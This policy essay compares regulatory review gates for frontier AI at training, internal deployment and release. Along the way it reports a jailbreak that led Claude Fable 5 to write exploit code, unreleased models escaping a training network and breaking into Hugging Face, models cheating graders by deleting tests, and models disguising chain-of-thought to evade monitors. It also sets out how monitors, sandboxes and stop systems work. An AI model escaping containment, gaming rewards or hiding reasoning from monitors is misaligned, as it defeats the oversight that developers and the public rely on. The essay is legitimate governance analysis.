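In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't set a standard that a model must meet to be deployed.

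The last design, from OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. OpenAI would itself have to submit to these tests. The requirement would take effect once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would assess each model with its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for whatever reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

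Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that an evaluator who can't withhold permission is not really a gate. She compares the arrangement to a well-funded government red team with a duty to disclose. She thinks publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for most risks, but not for the worst ones, because liability can't undo a catastrophe.

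Her objection to the deadline seems to me the more serious of the two. If two companies submit models in the same month and CAISI can test only one, the other is released untested, and we have no reason to expect it to be the safer one. A company might even gain by submitting when the agency is busy. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could bring a limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI's worry is reasonable, though, because an understaffed agency with no deadline could hold up the whole industry, and a president who wants to punish a company has less use for a tester without a veto.

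| Proposal | Who tests | Time for testing | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Periodic evaluations | A federal judge, at the department's request |
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body with government backing | Up to 30 days before release | Nobody at first, later the body |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Nobody |
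| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | No set period | The government, if the developer won't take part |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | A deadline set by Congress | Nobody |

Only the compulsory version of Hassabis's plan would require every frontier model to pass a test before release. Amodei uses stronger language about blocking models, but Anthropic's draft lets a model go on sale unless the government wins in court.

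### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Two events in 2026 show how pre-release testing works when no statute governs it.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5, in June. It says that before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable's safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak. According to TechCentral, they asked Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. It identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them.

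On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export control powers, which were designed mainly for physical goods, to forbid any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

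Anthropic said the letter gave no details, the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that in its letter the department cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future model releases. The department kept the right to restore the controls. Fable 5 began to return to customers on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

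Supporters of a statutory gate can fairly cite this case. The government had helped to test Fable before launch, but nobody had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be to keep a model off the market. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak were enough, no company could release a frontier model. A published pass mark would have forced that argument to take place before customers depended on the product. It might not have prevented the suspension, because Hassabis's scheme would leave the export powers in place. Anthropic's October draft goes further and would stop Commerce from shutting down a model without a judge and bar every other federal agency from suspending one.

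The case also shows that any review at release can miss problems. Outsiders found the weakness after launch despite thousands of hours of testing, and the public will usually find things that a small team missed. A release review therefore needs to be backed by the power to recall a model. Fable was at least easy to recall, since Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled and could turn it off in an evening.

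Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, which the legal news site Mondaq calls a first for a major model. AISI had no power to require the testing, and Mondaq says the decision exposes the limits of Britain's voluntary approach. Only a few months earlier, Anthropic had called for compulsory outside testing. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want a rule that also binds its competitors and still decline to accept the delay alone. But if the most prominent corporate supporter of testing can skip it, voluntary review depends on each company's goodwill at each launch.

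### A model already in use

A review just before public release comes late, which is the obvious objection to it. By then, the company's staff may have used the model for months, and a thief could have copied it at any time since pretraining. The break-in at Hugging Face and the September escape from OpenAI's training network both involved unreleased models.

Defenders reply that some dangers are better handled by permanent rules than by a single approval. A company has to protect its weights every day from the first useful checkpoint onwards, so security needs a standing rule with regular inspections. Anthropic's framework requires a security programme that covers weights, training systems and dishonest employees, with regular break-in tests and reports to the agency on the findings. The company acknowledges that a model that is safe to deploy is no longer safe if somebody steals it. OpenAI's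 blueprint also asks for protection of unreleased weights and for periodic checks by certified assessors on security and on how companies use their most capable models internally.

I find this reply convincing about theft but much less convincing about internal use. Of the four dangers on Anthropic's list, biological weapons and hacking depend largely on hostile users, whom a release review can keep out, but loss of control and automated research can arise without outside users. Anthropic would have companies report on their riskier internal models every six months, and a company could train, use and replace a model between two reports. Neither plan requires a company to wait for anyone's findings before its staff start using a model.

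Another defence is that harm inside one company is likely to be smaller, because staff are fewer than customers and the company can watch them more closely. This argument is reasonable for misuse, but less so for an AI agent that leaves the company's network and can then reach anyone else's. Amodei presents his proposal as right for the present stage. He expects that the most powerful systems may become more like nuclear materials than aeroplanes, perhaps soon, and that governments may then need stricter measures.

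### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, release is the last point at which a government or a company can prevent misuse. TechCentral notes that nobody can recall the copies after that.

Releasing a model's weights also removes most of the protections around a hosted product such as Fable 5. Anthropic relied on making jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, then on monitoring customers and shutting down the attacks that got through. It kept customers' data for 30 days to help with this. The publisher of downloadable weights can't see what users do, so it can't report incidents, a gap that Khan identifies in OpenAI's blueprint. Users can also train the model to stop refusing requests. A reviewer can reasonably test a hosted product with its safeguards on, but has to assume that somebody will remove them from downloadable weights, and should test what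 the model can do without them.

A mistaken approval of an open-weight model can therefore do much more harm, and some of the designs above suit these models poorly. Under OpenAI's deadline rule, a developer could publish weights because CAISI had run out of time, and a warning a week later would come too late to withdraw them. The power Anthropic proposes to limit models already in use would achieve little once the weights were public. Its framework also exempts a developer that earns under $500 million and spends under $1 billion a year, however capable the weights it publishes. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on capability might eventually make sense.

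Hassabis would apply his tests to all frontier models, open or closed, from any country. He has not explained how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than barriers, and has released his latest model as open source. The United States could keep such a model out of American products, but people elsewhere could still download it and use it against American targets. A national review requirement can protect the public from models with downloadable weights only if the government can enforce it against the developer, or if other countries require a similar review.

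## The case for reviewing models before internal deployment

In January 2025 the nonprofit testing group METR argued that a powerful AI model, unlike a car or a toy, can harm the public while it is still inside the company that built it. Crash-testing cars and checking toys for choking hazards before sale works well because these products mainly endanger their buyers and can hurt very few people while they are in the factory. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* names three ways in which a model could cause harm before its release.

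### Theft, insiders and the model itself

Testing a product's safeguards before release does little to prevent someone from stealing the model. A company can end misuse through a paid interface by closing the interface, but the weights remain at risk of theft for as long as they exist, even if nobody runs the model again. The risk of theft is therefore mainly an argument for reviewing security before training. A review before internal deployment comes late, but it could still help, because deployment usually puts the model on more machines and gives more people a way to reach it.

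People inside the company could also misuse the model. Developers can keep "helpful-only" versions, which aren't trained to refuse requests. METR gives the example of an image generator that will produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. An employee with a helpful-only version of a model that is good at hacking wouldn't need a jailbreak to misuse it. METR also worries that a handful of people could secretly decide how to use a very powerful system. Those people might be the company's managers, and the company's own review is a weak defence against them because they control it. This is one of the better reasons for having an outsider review models before internal deployment.

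Finally, the model may pursue goals that its developer did not intend. METR suggests it could sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company's computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. This was largely a forecast when METR wrote it, but since then unreleased OpenAI models have reached the internet from a training run and broken into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI has also paused internal use of a long-running model after failures that its tests had missed. The first two incidents are good evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but because they did not happen during ordinary work by staff, they give less support for holding a review at the start of internal use.

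METR considers testing before public release necessary but insufficient. It says companies should, at a minimum, also test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before anyone uses them.

METR recommended good practice and openness but did not ask for a regulator with a veto. Anthropic's chief executive now asks for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for legislation. According to the passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company would have to complete a risk assessment each time it began internal deployment of a new frontier model, and the government could block that deployment if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Anthropic's June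 framework had asked companies only to report on their riskier internal models every six months.

### Why the company may be the more dangerous setting

A frontier model's first users are its developer's staff. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) called oversight of this internal use a critical blind spot, because the most advanced systems will be used inside AI companies first and rules for that stage appeared to be absent. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write that internal use can last weeks or months before public release, and note that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

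Stricter review before public release could lengthen the period when only the developer can use a model. If a regulator holds a model back from the public for six months, the developer's staff can use it during that time, but nobody outside can use or study it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release unless development and internal deployment slow down too. Supporters of review before public release therefore have a reason to support review before internal deployment as well.

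Staff also tend to use a model under looser conditions than customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists reduced safeguards, wider permissions and very little outside visibility as typical. An engineer's copy may be able to edit the company's code and start jobs on its computers. It may have a thousandth as many users, but a single mistake or hostile act could affect the systems that every later model depends on.

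After release, customers, rivals and academics all look for faults, as the Amazon researchers did with Claude Fable 5. During internal deployment, only employees can look, and they may be busy, bound by confidentiality agreements or fond of the tool. A company can monitor its staff more closely than its customers, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it does, and its practice may change as a deadline approaches.

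Since METR wrote, the concern that has grown most is that a company will use the model to build its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes internal deployment as "upstream" of release, because the choices a company makes with its internal models determine which products exist later and when. Suppose a model has a slight tendency to hide its mistakes, and engineers use it to write training examples and grade the next model's answers. The next model could learn the same tendency, and the grader might not penalize it. A review at release would then examine a model whose training and test results both came partly from the faulty model.

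Some outside evidence suggests that a company's internal use of AI speeds up its development of new models. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, they reported that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers. The estimate is uncertain because METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Even at the low end of the range, developers would have less time to find a fault in an internal model before the next model inherits it.

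### What a reviewer would examine

A review before internal deployment mainly examines the model's role within the company, so much of the evidence concerns the company's own systems, whereas a review before public release tests the product against hostile customers. The risk assessments in Amodei's proposal would cover alignment, monitoring and security. A reviewer would also need to know what the model is allowed to do.

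*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines "privileged tasks" as those that shape the developer's own research or infrastructure: AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. This list is a useful starting point for reviewing a model's permissions. For each task, a reviewer could ask whether the model only suggests changes or makes them, and whether a person reads its work before it takes effect. A model that drafts code for an engineer to check needs a much weaker safety case than one that can change the training data without anyone checking first.

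A reviewer would also want to know how the company monitors the model: how much of its activity is recorded, what happens when the monitor raises an alarm, and how fast somebody can cut off access. All three can be tested. For example, a test team could tell the model to do forbidden things, such as copying a password file, and count how many attempts the monitor catches. If it catches 95 in 100, most plans that need many forbidden steps will probably fail, but one in twenty single acts will get through. The company should therefore not give the model any permission that would let a single act cause a catastrophe.

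A reviewer can check how secure a model's weights are by counting the people and machines with access to them and having specialists try to steal them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan blog, lists attempted theft among the tests that Amodei wants. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has recently set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many of those issues may have been minor, but a reviewer who had accepted the company's description of its security a few months earlier would have missed a good deal.

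In **tests of alignment**, evaluators give the model chances to misbehave, for instance by letting it finish a task by switching off its monitor. A bad result is more informative than a good one, because a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. The company can compensate for weak alignment evidence with narrow permissions and strong monitoring, which is a reason to judge all four subjects together.

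Companies will object, with some reason, that this review exposes trade secrets. A reviewer who examines a model's work on its successor will learn how the company trains models, which its rivals would like to know. Publishing the details could also help thieves. METR accepts that secrecy sometimes improves security, and compares this to newly found software flaws, which responsible researchers do not announce immediately. It asks companies to publish their policy for deciding what to build and how to contain it, but does not expect them to publish everything about their models.

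A common solution is to write two reports, one public and one confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes disclosures that could be divided between public documents and confidential reports to regulators. California already has a channel for such reports, because developers must send the state government summaries of their assessments of internal use. Amodei would also let companies give sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it, and he uses bank supervision as his model for evaluators who work inside the company. Bank examiners routinely read confidential files, so secrecy can limit who sees the evidence without ruling out a review.

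In practice, evaluators don't see everything. The blogger thezvi supports the arrangement but notes that companies have not given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. He also doubts that anyone can write a rule for risk reports that a determined company could not game. A regulator with the power to refuse approval can address the lack of access by treating missing evidence as a reason to refuse.

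### A waiting period as a gate

A waiting period is a simpler kind of gate. The company must wait a fixed number of days before using a new model for a particular purpose.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The company calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei wants the law to set a longer wait for every frontier company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could increase substantially. The legal requirement would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities".

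Anthropic's rule is narrower than a requirement to approve a model before any internal deployment. It keeps a new model out of research for 14 days, but staff could use the model for customer support or accounting on the first day. The wait also ends on schedule whatever the test results, and only a separate decision by the company can keep the model out of research after that. Amodei's proposed law would be stronger because it would combine the wait with a government power to block internal deployment.

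One purpose of the wait before internal deployment is to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which restrains the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The other purpose is to give testers time before the model can affect its successor. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, points out that some faults are hard to find quickly, including those that appear when a model works on long tasks, keeps a memory or operates in a swarm of copies. A model built for week-long tasks could complete only two, one after another, in 14 days, but twelve in 90. Testers can run many copies at once, but they can't do much to shorten the cycle of finding a fault, retraining the model and checking that the fault has gone. Two weeks leaves little time for that cycle.

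Her proposal shows how a legal wait might work:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights.
2. The clock starts. For a set number of days, beginning at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. It may continue to train it.
3. After the wait, staff may use that checkpoint for other work.

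The rule covers a family of models once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small updates don't trigger a new wait. Models below a certain level of capability don't have to wait. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that is already causing damage. annawang considered also stopping further training during the wait but decided against it, partly because that would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

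### What the wait costs

The second objection is that requiring review before internal use interferes with research. This objection is more serious for internal deployment than for public release, because researchers learn about a model by using it, and a delay can hold up dozens of projects. Amodei himself writes of "costly delays" from holding models back internally and commercially, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

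Two estimates suggest that the delay would be moderate. Both use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not independent. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and the estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

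The delays are this short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock count the short delays against the proposal, since Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. But they are also a good answer to the complaint that review would slow research, because waiting for a new model can't hold researchers back much if the old one is nearly as useful. A company that says the wait would cripple its research implies that the new model is much more powerful than the old one, and testing matters most in that case.

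In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI down outweigh the harm. They propose that, in the meantime, any rule should have few downsides even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous, and should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A wait of a few weeks before internal deployment plausibly meets the first criterion. A voluntary wait fails the second, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals a head start. A legally required wait would treat American companies alike, though it would not bind developers in China.

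### The exemption for safety work

The exemption exists because nobody can test a model without running it, and because a new model may be the best tool for finding flaws in software or in other models. But safety work is hard to separate from work on capabilities. For example, an engineer might ask the new model to find errors in the system that rewards models during training. Fixing those errors may stop the next model from learning to cheat, and will probably make it more capable too.

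Anthropic currently decides which side of the line such work falls on. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay mentions an evaluator who could judge the question but does not commit anyone to check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish that record. The blog also argues against the rule by quoting the same essay, where Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". This is a fair criticism of the current rule, but it would be much weaker if an evaluator could inspect the records.

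annawang's version has a narrower exemption, and this seems the better design. It allows safety testing, in which people study the new model. Anthropic's version allows safety work, in which the new model may itself do the research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* counts safety research among the privileged tasks, and for good reason: a model with hidden faults could do a great deal of damage by helping to write the tests meant to catch them. A company that wants to use the new model in this way during the wait should at least have to show what it may change and who checks its work.

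### Whether anyone outside would notice a breach

The third objection is that internal use leaves no public trace. Outsiders don't know when training finished, so they can't tell when the 14 days began or whether anyone used the model for forbidden research during them. The company can also describe a working tool as a research project. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that where rules cover "deployment" but exempt "research", an unclear boundary could let systems in operational use escape the rules altogether.

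If a developer files a hash of a model's weights, an auditor can later check whether the model that staff are using is the one that completed its wait, because altering the weights changes the hash. But the hash doesn't reveal whether anyone used the checkpoint early, or whether staff are using a checkpoint that the developer never filed. Detecting either requires records of which weights each job loaded, preferably from a system that the research teams can't edit. An embedded evaluator could compare those records with the list of filed checkpoints. This would require more access than companies have so far been willing to give, though less than reading all their research.

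METR also recommends much stronger protection for whistleblowers. Employees are well placed to notice if a new model appears in everyone's coding tools before the waiting period ends, but they are less likely to notice if a small team quietly uses it to improve the next training run, which is the use the waiting period is meant to prevent.

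## The case for reviewing safety before training begins

Most people who want a review before training also want reviews before internal deployment and public release. A regulator that reviewed only the training plan would make its decision when it knew least about the model. Supporters of a review before training have to show that it can prevent something the later reviews can't.

### Licensing development as well as deployment

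*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), written by 24 authors including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, sets out an early version of the argument. It gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly, which lets people get round the safeguards. It concludes that governments need to intervene during development, at deployment and afterwards.

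Among other powers, they consider licensing "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier models. They are more tentative about development. A company could meet all four of their minimum standards after training a model: assess its risks, let outside experts examine it, decide on deployment according to the risk, and respond to new information after release. Risk assessment before training is in a second list, of stricter practices that frontier models will probably need, along with avoiding large jumps in ability between generations and using the best available alignment techniques. They describe these practices as nascent.

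Anderljung and colleagues' definition of a frontier model provides a stronger argument for reviewing safety before training. It includes models that *could* have dangerous abilities as well as those that do, because many of the precautions apply before anyone knows whether a model has such abilities. A regulator could initially identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, which the developer can estimate before training begins. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition isn't precise enough for a law.

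The unpredictability of a model's abilities can be used to argue both for and against safety review before training. If nobody can foresee what a model will do, a reviewer can't say before training whether it will be dangerous. But the developer can't rule out danger either, and so should have its protections ready when the run starts. Whether to wait for evidence or require precautions depends on what could go wrong during the wait. In 2023 the clearest risk was theft of the weights. Since the OpenAI incidents of 2026, harm by the model itself has been a clear risk too.

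### A certification process with two approvals

*Certified Safe* (2024) turns the idea into a procedure, based mainly on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. Any model that a company plans to train with more than some large amount of computation enters the process, which has four main steps:

1. **Training authorisation.** The company needs the regulator's permission before it starts the run. The authorisation specifies the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how the model's abilities will progress, and checks on the agreed safety and security measures.
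2. **Certification basis.** While the regulator monitors the training, the two sides draw up the conditions for legal deployment. The regulator writes a list of specific requirements, and the company plans a set of experiments for each one.
3. **Demonstration.** After training come the experiments, the verification of their results and a check against every requirement.
4. **Deployment card.** If the model satisfies the whole list, the regulator issues a card stating the conditions of legal deployment, with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

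A requirement might be that the model, with its safeguards, does not give working attack code to an unknown customer. The company could propose that hired attackers spend 2,000 hours trying to get such code, and the two sides would agree on what counts as a failure.

The timing of the second step is a compromise between fixing the tests in advance, as the combined licence for reactors does, and choosing them at launch. Under *Certified Safe*, the two sides write the requirements during training, when checkpoints give some idea of what the model can do but nobody has the final results. But they negotiate while an expensive run is under way, so the regulator will be under pressure to settle.

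The scheme has only two approvals, but it also covers internal use. *Certified Safe* lists five major challenges, the first being that companies may deploy a model without permission, for instance internally. Companies therefore need the second approval before they deploy a model internally or release it to the public.

Controlling training as well helps guard against theft and evasion, since a company will find it harder to hide a model from a regulator that has followed it from the start. Training authorisation also puts the company's forecasts on record before the run begins. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating abilities at checkpoints to learn how predictable and manageable training is, and a regulator could compare each estimate with the forecast. A company whose forecasts are usually right deserves more trust in its next application, but if a model turns out much more capable than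 its developer expected, the regulator has a reason to pause the run and to be stricter next time.

The historical examples support review before release better than review before training. *Certified Safe* opens with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold in the United States in 1937. The manufacturer's laboratory had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity until patients died. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety before sale. But the medicine was harmless to the public while it stayed in the factory, so the case is weak evidence for requiring permission to develop a product.

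Aviation is a better model of competent certification. American airlines had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication, with over ten million flights a year. But *Certified Safe* acknowledges that aircraft and reactor engineers have physical tests with no equivalent for most of what a frontier model might do. It also lists the challenges of writing a complete list of requirements, designing reliable experiments for each, and finding a better filter than computation, since filtering by computation may catch many safe models. It urges governments and companies to prepare for a future regulator by improving evaluations, beginning to specify when a model is ready for deployment, and getting better at detecting large uses of computation. An agency that opened tomorrow could check a company's security before training, but it would struggle to write the certification basis.

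### From notice to permission

Belfield proposes phasing in the same approval requirement. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of a planned frontier training run. As models became more capable, a company would have to submit a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected abilities and risks, the company's information security and its plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on the case, or the law could require outside auditors to do the assessment. Eventually a regulator would have to approve the run, and would refuse unless it was confident that the risks were low enough. The company would need separate approval before deployment, and at that stage the regulator could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training.

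Under this sequence, officials could read several years of safety cases, compare them with the finished models and learn which kinds of evidence were reliable before having to decide whether to allow a training run. The drawback is that they would get the power to refuse a run last, perhaps after the one that most needed to be refused.

Belfield cites rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments, which already need advance approval, as precedents for the final step. These are closer to a training run than a drug or an aeroplane is, because the regulator is approving an activity rather than a product. It can approve an experiment without knowing the outcome if it is satisfied that the laboratory can contain any plausible result.

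Belfield argues that the burden on companies would be small, since they already plan and check a training run before spending so much on it, and sharing that work with a government would add little. This is plausible if a company only has to submit a notice or a safety case, but less so if it needs approval, because it may have to leave expensive chips idle while it waits.

The scheme also has a means of enforcement. Only companies that accepted oversight could gather the large numbers of advanced chips that a frontier run needs. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. One proposed check sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company's research stays private. Review before internal deployment has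 no comparable check, because staff can start using a finished model without any unusual demand for chips.

However, Belfield assumed that a few companies would carry out frontier runs only once or twice a year, each taking months and much of the company's computing power. That may still be true of pretraining, but RL runs can come much closer together. OpenAI rejected a successor to GPT-6 Astra within a month of Astra's release, and hopes to put the same base model through more RL. One approved pretraining run could therefore lead to several quite different models. Belfield concedes that the case for his scheme would weaken if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed, or if companies could spread training across many sites.

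### What each training gate could stop

A gate before pretraining and a gate before an RL run would work on different evidence and prevent different harms.

| | Before pretraining | Before an RL run |
|---|---|---|
| What exists | A design, data, a budget and a data centre | All of these and a model that testers can run |
| What a reviewer can check | Protection of the weights, the choice of data, the size of the step beyond the last model | The tasks and rewards, the sandbox, the network, the monitoring and the latest checkpoint |
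| What a refusal could stop | Creating a valuable model in a poorly protected data centre, or taking too large a step | Giving tools to a model in a leaky environment, or rewarding it for cheating |
| What would probably get through | Faults in systems that engineers haven't set up yet | Abilities and habits that appear late in the run |

Security is the easiest ground for refusing a pretraining run, because a regulator would only have to predict that somebody would want to steal the model, not how the model would behave. Belfield refers to a five-level security scale, SL1 to SL5, from the research organisation RAND. At SL3, a company can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, while the top levels are for attacks by states. In 2024 no AI company had reached SL3. A regulator could require SL3 for runs above one size and SL4 for runs above a larger size.

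A regulator could also limit how much stronger each new model is than the last, following the suggestion by Anderljung and colleagues that developers avoid large jumps in ability. If the new model is only slightly stronger, most of what testers learned about the last one probably still holds. If it is far stronger, they have to start almost from the beginning. However, the regulator can measure the increase in computation before training but not the increase in ability.

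A review before pretraining would miss problems like the DNS fault that allowed the September escape from OpenAI's training network. The reviewer could have approved a sound network design, and an engineer could have introduced the fault months later. A reviewer before the RL run could have had specialists attack the real network, with a reasonable chance of finding the fault. Somebody could still change a setting the next day, so the approval would have to require specialists to repeat these attacks throughout the run.

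The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a capability evaluation in which the model had tools and could reach other people's computers. A law that required approval only for "training" might not have covered it. Any approval required before RL runs should also be required before evaluations that give a model this kind of access.

### OpenAI's rules for RL runs

OpenAI's guidelines of late September 2026 show what a review before an RL run could examine. They cover only RL training and call for evidence on alignment training, containment and monitoring.

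Alignment training is meant to make a model act as intended, but reinforcement learning rewards success, and a model can sometimes succeed by cheating. If its task is to make a program pass a set of tests, for example, it might delete the tests. A model rewarded for this learns to cheat more often. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to clean the training data, using both AI agents and human reviewers, and to make the graders that score each attempt penalise exploits. Developers should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which the result blocks further progress.

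The graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts. If a grader rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and still cheat. Monitors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and says it evaluates this during training as well as before deployment.

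To test containment, the company recommends using its own models as attackers. Engineers take checkpoints from frontier runs and have them attack the sandbox, the research systems around it and the outer network boundary, then fix any weaknesses they find. They also test every service that the model could touch during training, such as a stored copy of internet pages. Asking a capable model to escape is dangerous, so the guidelines call for a safety analysis first. Developers should keep records of each agent's actions in storage that can't be altered once written, which makes it harder for a model to hide what it did.

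The third area is live monitoring, set to accept some false alarms to avoid missing real problems. A serious alert goes to a person on call, and the affected run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert within a set time. This is a sensible default, since otherwise a model could keep running overnight while the engineer slept. But the rule offers less protection against bad judgement, because a person can acknowledge an alert without understanding it.

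In August, OpenAI's monitoring depended more on people. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. It then expected its teams to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. A model might therefore act for about an hour before anyone stopped it. The monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computation spent on the activity it covered. A regulator that required it would impose a substantial cost, though probably a smaller one than stopping all training after an escape.

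The decision to go ahead depends on the outside colleague's dissenting report and the vetoes of the three senior leaders. Individual vetoes are stricter than a vote because one unconvinced leader can stop the run. OpenAI reportedly also wants the leaders in charge of a run to be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and wants this to count in their performance reviews. If a model proves to be misaligned, staff should be able to trace what they used it for, such as generating data or grading other models, and undo the effects where necessary.

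All of these reviewers are internal, and the research leader with a veto may also be responsible for the run. The dissenter must keep working with the people whose plan they criticized. thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He would also count an attempted breach as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. This is a good amendment because a reviewer can learn as much about what the model will try from a failed escape as from a successful one. He thinks a company that followed all the guidelines would be far ahead of current practice but would still lack an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

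In November OpenAI linked the safety cases to its computer systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which requires every research job that uses a model as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. Each job receives an identification number, and whenever it needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds, and if Control Room breaks down, every request for model output fails. The requirement covers evaluations and data processing as well as training, so it would apply to a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

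A regulator could use a mechanism like this. If an outside body kept the list of approved safety cases, a job without approval would get no output from the model, and nobody would have to rely on a researcher to wait for permission. The link would prove only that somebody had approved a case, so inspectors would still need to check that the job kept to the tools and setting the case described.

The outside groups now working at OpenAI may supply some independent evidence. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will assess a set of claims, including that training did not give the model an incentive to work against its developer and that monitors could detect any reasoning behind such behaviour. A team of six will spend four months on the work and publish two reports. Their findings may arrive after the training run they study has finished, but could still inform the review of the next run.

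### Where the company's stages begin

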